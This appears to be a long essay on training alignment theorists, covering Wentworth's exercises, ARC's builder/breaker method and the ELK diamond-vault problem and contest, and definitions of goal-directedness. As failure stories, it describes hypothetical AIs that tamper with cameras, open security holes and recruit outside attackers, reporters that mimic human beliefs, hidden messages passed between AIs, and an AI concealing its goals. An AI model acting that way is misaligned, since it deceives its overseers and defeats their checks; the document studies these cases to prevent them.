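Wentworth wished he had first given Aysajan an exercise in coming up with concrete examples. One person reads the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and stops after every sentence to describe a concrete example of what it might be about, guessing where necessary. The partner complains that the example isn't concrete enough. In a second version, one person explains an argument and the other keeps demanding examples. Wentworth found that "approximately 100% of people" are not annoying enough in this role.

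He took the habit from the physicist Richard Feynman. When mathematicians told Feynman a theorem, he imagined a ball and changed it to fit each condition, making it green or hairy. If the conclusion wasn't true of his hairy green ball, he said the theorem was false.

Wentworth taught a second group online later in 2022, and a participant named Rohan described the sessions day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group practiced on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, if you move the points of a disk around continuously, keeping them inside the disk, at least one point ends up where it started. For example, the center stays put if you rotate the disk, and a whole line stays put if you flip it over. Examples also show why the theorem needs its conditions. If you move every point halfway toward one point on the rim, only that rim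 point stays where it is, so the theorem would be false for a disk without its edge.

The exercise provides real feedback when the theorem has been proven. If a reader's example seems to meet the conditions but contradict the conclusion, he has misread something and can go back to find out what. If he is instead testing an unproven claim about AI, he learns only that the claim and his example disagree, and he has to decide which to reject.

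### Turning a party into a conjecture

In the conjecture workshop, one participant tries to turn an intuitive argument into a mathematical claim while a partner facilitates. Wentworth illustrates the steps using a small party as an example.

The theorist begins with a story in which he wants ten people in one room on a particular night. If each of them could be doing any of 100 things, there are 100^10, or 10^20, ways the night could go, and he wants one of them.

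Next he makes the concrete claim that many of his actions have to "point in the same direction". If half of the ten calendar invitations give a different time or place, there is no party. So far the facilitator's task is to ask for a physical example of anything vague, which here means asking what a "direction" is.

Then the theorist says that, in general, a system's actions have to point consistently in the same direction to steer part of the world into a small set of its possible states. The facilitator makes him repeat this slowly, name each thing in it, and say what kind of thing each one is. One useful question is whether a direction belongs to a single action or is a relation between several.

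The fourth step is to write the claim formally. In Wentworth's attempt, many of the actions must choose an outcome in some top percentile of E[log P′(X)], where X is the state of the world that night, P′ is a probability distribution over the states in which the party succeeds, and E is the average over everything that might happen. An action scores high if the night is then likely to look like a successful party.

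In the last step, which Wentworth calls wiggling, the theorist pictures the example and considers what can change without spoiling it. Anything that can vary in the example should also be able to vary in the mathematics, and vice versa. The facilitator asks questions about this but doesn't answer them.

Wentworth gives the formula only as an illustration and doesn't wiggle it himself, but wiggling it exposes at least two problems. One is that the formula scores each action separately, while the story was about whether the actions agree with each other. The party's date can vary, as long as everyone gets the same one. Suppose P′ treats Friday and Saturday parties as equally good. An invitation for Friday then scores as well as an invitation for Saturday, so the host could send five of each, get a top score for every invitation, and have no party.

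The chance of success can vary too. P′ gives probability zero to nights without a party, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Every real invitation leaves some chance that the party fails, so every invitation has an average score of minus infinity, and the top percentile is meaningless. The theorist can fix this by giving near misses a small probability, but then he has to decide how bad a party with nine guests would be, which he left out of his story.

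A conjecture needs more than a good formula. In a comment on Rohan's account, Wentworth wrote that it usually needs two sets of properties, one to assume and one to derive. Many people in the online group made a concept precise and stopped there, so "they didn't have an actual claim". Wentworth blamed himself for not stressing this.

In the party example, the theorist could assume that the host makes a very unlikely outcome likely, and try to prove from this that many of his actions favor that outcome. Stated this way, the conjecture is false, because one message to a group chat can bring all ten people together. The host needed ten invitations only because each one reached one guest.

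The theorist must therefore also assume a limit on what one action can do. If each guest has a 1 in 100 chance of turning up uninvited, one invitation can make the full party at most 100 times more likely. Raising its probability from 1 in 10^20 to one half means multiplying it by 5 × 10^19. Nine invitations can multiply it by at most 10^18, so the host needs at least ten. "Pointing in the same direction" now means making the same outcome more likely. The same argument works for other limits and outcomes.

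The result is a theorem, but an almost trivial one. The theorist has learned more from the assumption he had overlooked. He would have to check that assumption before applying the theorem to an AI, because the AI might start a single program that does everything else, much like the message to the group chat.

### Framing, existing evidence and fast experiments

For the framing exercise, participants find three examples of a concept, such as stable equilibrium, that don't resemble any they have thought of before. They then use the concept to work out what might be interesting about each one. One example could be supermarket lines, which even out as people move to the shorter ones. A participant could ask how quickly this happens and what would stop it. Wentworth thinks the main difficulty in applying mathematics is noticing where it applies, and that unusual examples also show which parts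 of a concept are essential.

This could have helped the mentee who defined a goal as bringing about the same end state from many starting points and restoring it after a disturbance. That is nearly the definition of a stable equilibrium, so anyone who had just spent ten minutes listing unusual equilibria would probably have thought of the marble in a bowl.

In the existing evidence exercise, participants take a claim and ask what we would already see if it were true. Rohan's group looked for the closest real analogy to an alignment strategy. For debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, the analogy was a jury trial. Wentworth thought the poor record of juries was a bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree, but wanted to hear the best case for debate first. How relevant the record is depends on why juries go wrong. If jurors are easily swayed by confident speakers,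 the problem may well carry over to debates between AI systems, but if they go wrong because a judge has excluded evidence, it may not. The exercise takes little effort and can show that a claim conflicts with things everyone knows, but the participants choose the analogy, and Rohan found it hard to think of good ones.

Fast experiment design is for claims that someone could test on a real system. Wentworth wants participants to find a way of looking at the system that would settle the question and might also reveal something they hadn't thought to ask, because a test that only answers yes or no gives at most one bit of information. For example, an experimenter can compute the singular values of a matrix inside a neural network, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. If one value is large and the rest are close to zero, nearly all the information is passing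 through a single dimension. If three are large, she has learned something she wasn't looking for.

Wentworth admits that this exercise relied heavily on him telling each group whether its idea was the right kind. Participants were learning to match his judgment, and nothing in the exercise tested whether his judgment was good.

In other exercises, participants could test their answers directly. They estimated how long a program would take to run, then ran it. The online group had to work out where a metal ball would land after rolling down a toy car track on a table and put a cup there, ideally getting it right the first time. People learn from these tasks how often they are wrong when they feel sure, but the tasks are much further from alignment theory than the conjecture workshop, where nobody could run anything to check the result.

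### How well the training worked

Wentworth wrote in *MATS Models* that people reported getting a lot of value from doing each workshop once, but that he had "no idea" how often they should repeat the workshops or whether the skills last at all. Such reports show that the sessions were engaging and gave people ideas. They are weaker evidence of skill, because people can enjoy a session and remember it well without working any differently a month later.

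Rohan's account is more informative because he says what he couldn't do. The online program ran for six weeks, with four sessions a week of usually about an hour, so it was far less intensive than the full-time teams Wentworth had come to favor. Rohan liked an exercise in which small groups tried to define the boundary of an agent mathematically, and was surprised by how manageable it felt. In the conjecture workshop he couldn't think of a suitable claim in time and used one that "didn't really make sense". He didn't get far with the main experiment, and he spent the writing week learning about his topic and didn't finish the article. He rated the program very good overall and said it had given him a sense of which skills Wentworth considers useful. He thought most of the value of Wentworth's feedback on participants' plans came from stray remarks he found interesting, and that people could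 get the same from reading Wentworth's posts.

Another participant remembered struggling with the same exercises, and Wentworth agreed that many of them had needed more time. He also warned that people can't tell in advance which exercises will help them, so they should try them all. He may be right, but this advice makes the program hard to criticize, since anyone who got little from one exercise can always be told to try the next.

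Some of the 2022 trainees published their work. One team spent eight days on an intuitive argument from Wentworth that a network that compresses its training data needs fewer of its parameters to store it, so the others can vary without increasing its errors. In *Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022), the team reported some progress in making this argument precise, but thought that probably none of it was new to specialists. This is a respectable result for trainees, and they could at least compare their work with what already existed. Another team began by arguing in a shared document about what the central problem of alignment was, and published a cleaned-up version as *The Core of the Alignment Problem is...* (2022). They started with this question even though Wentworth's experience with Aysajan suggested leaving problem choice until later.

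A mentor could test whether the exercises work by giving trainees a set of plausible conjectures, some of them false, before the program and six months after it, and counting how many of the false ones they refute. A comparison group that spent the same hours reading papers would show whether the exercises caused any improvement. The test would not measure whether trainees choose better problems.

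MATS has continued to offer this kind of training with other mentors. Its page on Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, describes his approach as primarily deconfusion research. Wentworth's research still follows the habits he taught. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he says he gets feedback on his theory of abstraction by checking how the mathematics applies to ordinary physical systems. His standard example is a gas in a box, where the chaotic motion of the molecules soon makes everything about them unpredictable except a few quantities, such as total energy.

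One reader of the 2025 plan objected that Wentworth goes straight from a few examples to a general theory, which makes the theory too simple. For instance, the reader thought it lumps together particular objects, such as one tree, with general concepts, such as "tree". If the reader is right, the prototypical examples exercise carries the same risk, because it trains people to produce a vivid example quickly, and the first one that comes to mind usually fits the theory. The framing exercise partly guards against this because participants have to find examples unlike any they have seen before. A mentor could go further and have someone who has never heard the theory choose the examples.

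## Proposing and breaking alignment plans at the Alignment Research Center

At ARC, a builder proposes a plan, and a breaker tries to make it fail by finding examples the builder would overlook. One person can play both roles, as Christiano did when he explained the method in *My research methodology* (2021).

He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He started with a training algorithm, described just fully enough to discuss, and tried to tell a plausible story in which it produced such an AI. If he couldn't think of one, he made the algorithm more specific, because a specific algorithm is easier to find fault with. If he could, he added detail until the story either contradicted something he knew about the world or looked like something that could really happen. He kept the algorithm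 for the time being if he found a contradiction, and otherwise changed it or looked for another.

An algorithm also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning that the safe AI would cost far more than an ordinary one or do far less. Without this rule, the builder could always win by proposing an AI that does nothing.

### From human feedback to imitative generalization

Christiano's first example is training on human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for a plan whose video would get a high rating.

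In the failure story, the AI's predictive model understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways the raters can't see and use it to feed the cameras a false picture. A faked outcome can look better than any the AI could really achieve, so the search selects one of these plans. Christiano then adds detail by supposing that the AI is designing a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody notices, and sends a harmless-looking email that asks an outside attacker for help. The attacker corrupts the benchmarks people use to judge the cluster. None of this contradicts anything Christiano knows, so he rejects the algorithm, although he considers it far from certain that this would happen in practice.

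The next proposal gives the raters AI assistants, which could point out consequences of a plan that the raters had missed. In iterated amplification, people with assistants train better assistants, and everyone handles hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. But the AI may have found its model of the world through gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which gradually adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. That model can predict things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. The search that produced it was too large for assistants to repeat in pieces, so the assistants can't find out what is happening off screen. People who refuse to use the model are no longer competitive, but if they use it, the AI may again find a plan that hacks the cameras.

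Christiano's third example, imitative generalization, restricts the search to models of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help. It looks for one that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the videos. The person could then use the model to work out whether someone has tampered with a camera.

In this case, the best model describes the world as atoms, and the video data is easy to read off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. The model can therefore predict every pixel without mentioning people or cameras. The person needs a statement that connects atoms to cameras, but adding one makes the model longer without improving its predictions, and the search favors simple models. For example, if the statement takes 20 bits, a common way of scoring simplicity makes the longer model about a million times less probable at the outset. Nothing in the data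 offsets this penalty, so the search leaves the statement out.

Christiano looked more closely at the story and found it inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer it runs on, down to the last atom, which no computer can do. He allowed himself "a temporary sigh of relief" and then repaired the story. The AI has to model some parts of the world only approximately, but its concepts could still be more fine-grained than human ones, or alien to us. The person would again have good predictions and no way to connect them to anything they care about. After more thought, he decided that this version could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

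In this last example, the first story failed a check that required no experiment or expert's verdict. Christiano then separated the impossible detail from the difficulty, which didn't depend on it. A beginner could easily have stopped too early, either by believing the first story or by assuming that its failure removed the difficulty.

### Why the worst case gives fast feedback

Researchers need experiments to find out how an algorithm usually behaves, because that depends on what neural networks tend to learn and how this changes as the networks grow. Some of those experiments would require systems nobody has built. To show that an algorithm fails in the worst case, researchers need only one consistent story of how it could fail, and the story can be about a very simple situation, so they can rule out several of a builder's ideas in an afternoon.

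Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, saw this as a partial remedy for the shortage of feedback in alignment theory. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), he wrote that the field had no natural feedback loops and little mentorship, so people could easily spend years making "fake progress". At ARC, researchers could expect to produce and reject concrete proposals every day.

Failing to find a counterexample proves little, though, and Christiano did not expect a proof of safety. At best, he hoped for convincing arguments and some years in which people looked for a failure story without finding one, followed by practical work that would take far more resources than the theory. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that seems to work at 25 to 50 percent. If he failed, he hoped to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment is hard.

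People can also disagree about what counts as plausible. A computer scientist can write down the exact graph (a set of points and the links between them) on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can write down a whole world. Christiano answers that theorists seldom write out the graph either. They start from a vague hard case, such as two dense clusters joined by two links, and they know from practice which vague cases they could make exact. He also mentions early cryptography, where researchers who did not yet have a definition of security told stories about how someone might learn part of a secret. Cryptographers soon had definitions and could prove things, though, while alignment researchers still rely on stories.

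Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how Christiano knows when a story is good enough to justify abandoning an algorithm. Shah recalled a hard case that people had raised early on against iterated amplification, in which the helpers must translate between two languages but each knows only one. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He added that he had probably always had some story about how amplification could fail, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. Christiano therefore did not apply his rule mechanically, and a mentee will probably need a mentor's help both to find the stories and to decide when to give up on an idea.

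### A diamond and two ways of answering

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, thinks most people have at least a vague picture of empirical research, in which someone explores data, forms a hypothesis and runs an experiment that could refute it. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022), he suggests that they have no equally mechanical picture of theoretical research, so they don't know how to do it or doubt that it can make progress. Most of his account came from long conversations with Christiano, much as Thurston learned what a proof was by talking to other mathematicians.

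Few people can have those conversations, but ARC had already written down something similar. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented a problem as a game between a builder and a breaker, and included the moves that failed. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC recommended the document as the clearest way to understand its methodology.

The problem, ELK for short, concerns an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The AI predicts what the camera will show and chooses plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. The AI's predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict the video. The problem is how to train the AI to reveal what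 it knows.

The builder first proposes adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly when they can't be sure.

The breaker then describes a world in which this fails. In that world, the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human net has one for where the diamond is. An honest reporter, which the report calls the direct translator, searches the points for the diamond and gives its location in human terms. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

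In the training cases, people know what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when the AI swaps the diamond for a fake that nobody can detect. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there. Nothing in the training data favors the translator, and if people mislabeled any cases, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

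The builder may argue that this world is inconsistent, or that training would find the translator after all. Otherwise the builder has to propose something else. Christiano and colleagues go through three more rounds.

In the first proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the video with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator uses number 9 while the observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90. The observer is fooled, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives wrong answers in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates someone who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well in training as an honest one, but it still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

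The builder's next idea is to have AI assistants teach people the physics. The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than any process people can follow. With the same compute, the AI would then know things that even the assisted humans don't. In the last of these rounds, the builder tries imitative generalization, and the breaker points out that the best model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. People who adopted that model would no longer know how to label the videos.

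To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows better. This rule helps beginners avoid disputes like the one over the marble in the bowl, because they will rarely disagree about whether a diamond is in a room. It also narrows the game by excluding the concepts that people disagree about, which are the ones agent foundations tries to clarify.

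### The public contest of 2022

In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit ideas in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Entries had to survive every counterexample ARC had described so far. ARC offered $5,000 for any entry that did, and $50,000 for a sufficiently promising idea that it hadn't considered or that took a new idea to break. It also promised to try to answer every clarifying question, "no matter how 'dumb'", and to respond to rough outlines with a short verdict such as "This definitely doesn't qualify."

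This gave each person very little mentoring, but it reached far more people than ARC could have taken on as apprentices. Karnofsky thought making a single move in a game would be much easier for newcomers than working on an open problem, especially with several examples to imitate. He also thought he learned most from asking naive questions. When he read a draft of the report, he asked why a few very simple steps wouldn't solve the problem. The authors had assumed readers would see why, but they added an explanation after he asked.

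Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education and spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. His proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had been eligible for prize money. He didn't regard them as real progress on alignment, though he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it. A manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had never done technical safety research, took a week off to try. The report's counterexamples to similar ideas didn't defeat the resulting proposal, but a very similar new counterexample did. The manager felt that most of the learning had happened in the first three days. These accounts suggest that motivated outsiders could learn to take part within a week or so, but they are weak evidence about the average reader, because both people chose to enter and Karnofsky was promoting the contest.

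ARC also hoped to find people to hire. One of its employees wrote in the same discussion that a newcomer with a technical degree who produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours would be a "pretty good fit" for alignment research. The employee stressed that people who failed to do this might still be good at the work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* list 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, totaling $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

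Most entries belonged to a few families, and ARC had a counterexample for each. Some entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same, even if different things happened. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a dishonest reporter can pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among accounts of events that fit the video.

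Sixteen people or teams won prizes for versions of a better idea, rewarding answers that help another AI with some task. Random answers shouldn't help much. ARC replied that a reporter could hide messages to the other AI in its answers. The simplest way is to vary the wording. If the builder prevents that, the reporter could use details nobody can check against the video, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

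Another entrant wanted the reporter's answers to change only slightly when the world changes slightly, and proposed measuring the change in the world by the change in the predictor's state. ARC pointed out that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely change the state but greatly change what it describes.

In many of these proposals, the builder has checked that one bad reporter would score poorly but hasn't asked which reporter would score best. ARC had warned entrants that the breaker would probably imagine a model that deliberately pursues whatever quantity the training rewards. In the first week, a mentor could teach mentees to ask which reporter would score best, but they may still need practice applying the question, since even the published counterexamples were not always clear to readers. In the contest discussion, one person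 posted two outlines that ARC considered already covered and asked ARC to explain why.

ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest. It also reported that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. The contest can't show whether the entrants converged because these ideas occur to anyone who thinks about the problem, or because they shared a framing after reading the same report, with the same diamond and the same two reporters.

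ARC's work on ELK later became more mathematical. ARC released a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, a problem it described at the time as central to its approach. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless we know of a connection. For example, mathematicians estimate how often two numbers that differ by 2 are both prime by multiplying the chances that each is prime, then correcting for known connections, such as the fact that if one number is odd, so is the other.

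### Finding the hard part

Each of Christiano's plans solves a real problem. Assistants notice consequences that raters miss, and imitative generalization can find models that assistants couldn't have worked out step by step. But in every plan, people still can't tell what the AI knows about the things they care about. This is the hard part, the obstacle that remains after the easier problems are solved. It is easier to recognize after seeing it in three plans. Someone who had studied only iterated amplification might have concluded that the problem was how to split up questions.

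Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the problem, recommends in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) that beginners mainly practice breaking full proposals for a safe and useful AI. People who work only on components, he warns, "won't learn about shell games", in which the hard part of a plan keeps moving out of whichever component someone is examining. He suggests breaking five proposals, doing something else for a while, then inventing one or two and breaking those, along with others from the literature. He thinks beginners should do five or ten times as much of this as they otherwise would.

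Benson-Tilsen also wants mentees to generalize boldly when a plan fails. A mentee might claim that no plan can work unless it gives people access to what the AI knows, and then look for a plan that works without it. This reverses the game, because the mentee now proposes an obstacle and tries to break it with a plan. He advises mentors to be firm but abstract, like a climbing coach who tells people to try more varied methods but lets them decide where to put their feet. He gives no evidence for any of this and says his success as a mentor is unknown.

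Wentworth's game tree exercise can serve the same purpose. One branch might begin with human feedback, continue with raters who can't see the tampering, and then split into repairs such as assistants or more cameras. A failure that recurs at the ends of different branches is a good candidate for the hard part.

Demski wants mentees to play this game before they choose a research topic. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), he observes that alignment has a number of established sub-problems but no plan that fits them together, so someone who picks one can't be very confident that solving it would contribute to anything. In his exercise, mentees play with the top-level goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe until they have a vague but plausible plan, and then ask which of its terms need better definitions. The mentee who spent a week defining "goal" would then have a reason to prefer one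 definition over another, because he would know which step of which plan depended on it.

Demski treats the game as cooperative, with the builder trying not to miss good plans and the breaker trying not to accept bad ones. A helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out the largest number of similar proposals. If the breaker can find only a small technical flaw, that is a good sign for the plan, and the builder should state the plan more formally. In Demski's view, a good plan has clearly stated assumptions that are as few and as plausible as possible.

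His example is the quantilizer, a proposed AI that does not search for the very best action. It starts from a fairly safe source of actions, such as imitation of a human, and chooses at random among the best few percent. Suppose that one in a million of the human's actions would be catastrophic, and that the AI chooses from the best 1 percent. Even if all the catastrophic actions are in that 1 percent, they make up only one in 10,000 of it. The builder doesn't have to define a catastrophe and only has to assume that humans rarely cause one. The breaker now has something definite to attack. If the AI makes 10,000 independent choices, for instance, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 63 percent. The builder then has to limit the number of choices or find a safer source. (The figures are invented.)

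### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Demski's post that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

Turner's example is an AI that first learns by imitation and then gets rewards for approaching diamonds. He conjectured that such a network would not start with a detailed model of its own training, so the early rewards would strengthen an interest in diamonds and leave little chance for an interest in the reward itself to develop. A breaker will ask what happens if the AI comes to care about the reward anyway. In Turner's experience, people tended to conclude that basic reinforcement learning was hopeless and then design something much more complicated. He would rather ask under what training conditions the breaker's scenario would occur,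 and run experiments to find out.

Demski replied that a builder is free to make this argument. If the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. The builder can also answer with probabilities. Suppose the plan depends on at least one coin landing heads, and the breaker says that they might all land tails. The chance of that is about one in a thousand with ten coins, which may be far too high if the result would be a catastrophe, but the builder can ignore it with billions of coins. Demski suspected that Turner was describing a bad habit, in which people treat every counterexample as decisive and forget to return to plans they dropped. Turner largely agreed, and said that he was criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it.

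This reply works for Demski's version of the game, but less well for ARC's. In ARC's worst-case version, a failure story counts even if it is improbable, so the builder can't defend a plan by saying the failure is unlikely. A researcher who wanted the best plan available today would indeed reject good plans by using this standard. But Christiano had a different aim, and he recommended doing experimental work in parallel, partly because he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming.

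Demski notes that newcomers often mistake a breaker's "what if" for a confident prediction. After a few months of practice, a mentee may remember that human feedback "fails" and forget that it failed only in the worst case. A mentor could have mentees write down, next to each plan they reject, the assumption that would have saved it and roughly how likely that assumption is to hold, so that they can return to the plan if the evidence changes.

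Turner and Demski still disagreed about how much experiments could contribute. Turner expected work on current networks to reduce the uncertainty substantially. Demski admitted to a bias against such work, because he didn't see how to generalize confidently from today's networks to much more capable ones. Another round of the game is unlikely to settle the question, because builder and breaker both rely on their answer to it when judging which stories are plausible.

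## Testing definitions of agency, goals and corrigibility

A mentee who follows Demski's advice ends up with a rough plan and a few words it depends on. One step might be to keep the AI from acquiring goals of its own, so the mentee needs a definition of "goal". The mentor needs ways to find the flaws in that definition before the mentee builds on it for a year.

### How to criticize a definition

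The mentor can begin with cases on which everyone agrees. For example, a definition of "goal" should include a dog looking for food and exclude a rock. Shimi's habit of listing such cases before formalizing helps because a mentee who already has a definition will be tempted to change their judgments about the cases to fit it.

The mentor then looks for a part of the definition that someone could fill in freely. For example, if a system has a goal whenever it "maximizes some utility function", anyone can watch the system first and then pick a function that its behavior maximizes, so every system has a goal.

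A definition can pass these checks and still be useless for its purpose. Someone who wants to know which AI systems might resist shutdown needs a definition that picks out systems more likely than others to resist. A biologist who studies how bacteria find sugar may need a different one.

Repairs to a definition need checking too. If the mentee responds to a counterexample by adding "and is not a rock", he has excluded that case without learning why the definition failed, and it will still fail on a brick. A good repair also gives the right answer in cases he wasn't thinking of when he made it.

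Philosophers have long found goal-directedness hard to define. Matthew Tugby discusses attempts to define it by what a system would do in other circumstances, and finds it difficult to avoid counterexamples, circularity and triviality all at once. He compares the problem to defining dispositions such as fragility. If "fragile" meant "would break if dropped", a wine glass packed in foam wouldn't count as fragile, but it is. Adding "unless something prevents it" would make a steel ball count as fragile too, because its hardness prevents it from breaking.

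### The trivial utility function

The mentee who defined "goal" using utility functions already knows that even a rock meets his definition. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the same kind of made-to-order utility function against a well-known argument about AI risk. According to that argument, an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function follows a strategy that another strategy beats. A superintelligent AI wouldn't make such mistakes in ways we could notice, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximizer, and such maximizers are dangerous.

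Shah replied that any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action after each possible history, maximizes some utility function. One such function, U(h, a), is 1 if the policy picks action a after history h and 0 otherwise, so the policy gets the top score at every step. Shah's test cases include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximize a utility function, but neither has a goal in the ordinary sense.

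Shah also asked whether the definition supports the worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. He imagined a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. This function is slightly wrong, but the mistake would lead to nothing worse than a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense only for functions that are wrong about something important, and the theorems about coherent choice don't show that an AI would have such a function.

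This counterexample had a small flaw. A commenter who had coauthored an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that an agent loses only one point by deviating. Suppose the policy leads to a dead end after three steps, for a total of three points. An agent that deviates on the third step and escapes loses one point but can collect ten more by following the policy from then on, so the original policy is no longer the best one. We can fix this by giving the agent no further points once it has deviated. Shah agreed, and said he had assumed that the agent never reaches an end.

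Other readers accepted the counterexample but disputed what follows from it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but incomplete. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence considerations can make goal-directed behavior more likely without logically guaranteeing it. One response to Grace was that a better argument from probability wouldn't fill the gap until we have a better definition. If "maximizes expected utility" applies to every system, we can't say that advanced AI is especially likely to do it.

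### Requiring the goal to be simple

An obvious fix is to require that the utility function be simpler than the behavior it explains. Shah's function fails this test for most systems because it contains the whole policy. Shah expects an AI that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to usually be goal-directed, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this idea precise. It describes a system either as a device, using a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, using a goal and the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for reaching that goal. In the most general version, each extra bit in a description halves its prior probability. The paper then uses Bayes' rule to compare how well the two kinds of description predict what the system does.

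The definition gives sensible results on their informal examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newtonian physics is the better description. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo is a very long list of numbers, and "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

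Orseau and colleagues also moved a triangle around a grid containing four colored balloons and used their program to assess its paths. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than a hundred million times as probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. The repair therefore makes a real distinction between pursuing a goal inefficiently and not pursuing one.

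The verdicts depend on which goals the observer considers, though. One triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the program classed it as a device. The program's list of possible goals contained only the four balloons, not avoiding walls, which someone might have called the triangle's goal. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. It looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal, and then it looked like an agent.

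In the general version, the language can describe every possible device, including a program that takes a goal and works out the best actions. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding that program, which lengthens the description by a fixed amount however complicated the agent's behavior is. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time. But this scheme doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers propose, for example, doubling the penalty for long goals. A mentor should ask for an independent reason why the factor is two, because without one the doubling only excludes the counterexample.

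The repair also fails on very simple systems. "Stay where you are" is about as short as "never moves", so whether a rock has a goal depends on the language we use to describe it. The opposite error, overlooking a goal that a system does have, matters more for alignment. Suppose an AI has a complicated goal and is waiting for an opportunity to pursue it. So far it has done exactly what its operators asked, and a simple rule describes that perfectly. By this standard it looks like a device, although the definition was meant to identify systems like it.

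### Defining agents by how they adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. A twitching robot doesn't qualify, because it would go on twitching whatever the effect. Neither does the marble in the bowl, which would still roll to the bottom if that set off an alarm. A thermostat doesn't qualify either, because if we replaced its heater with a cooler, it would keep turning the cooler on in a cold room. The definition fits its purpose well, because a system that finds another way to get a result when the first stops working is harder to control.

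A trained neural network is harder to classify. Suppose it has learned to play a game, and someone swaps two of the buttons after training has ended. The network may fail to adapt, like the thermostat, and keep pressing the same buttons as before. But if the swap had come before training, training would have produced a different policy. The mentee has to decide whether "would adapt" includes adaptation through training, because the answer can determine whether the network counts as an agent.

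*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a related objection to the algorithm that Kenton and colleagues use to find agents in a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. The algorithm finds an agent if the model includes variables for the mechanisms behind a system's behavior but finds none if we leave them out, although the two models are essentially the same. The user also has to specify which variables represent utilities, which is part of what the user wants to find out. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a degree, based on how well we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a goal.

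A mentee in the Astra Fellowship, working with the researcher Richard Ngo in early 2024, also treated coherence as a matter of degree. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* builds on the fact that some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than other policies are. It defines a policy's coherence by the probability of getting that policy when we draw a reward function at random and then choose a policy that is optimal for it.

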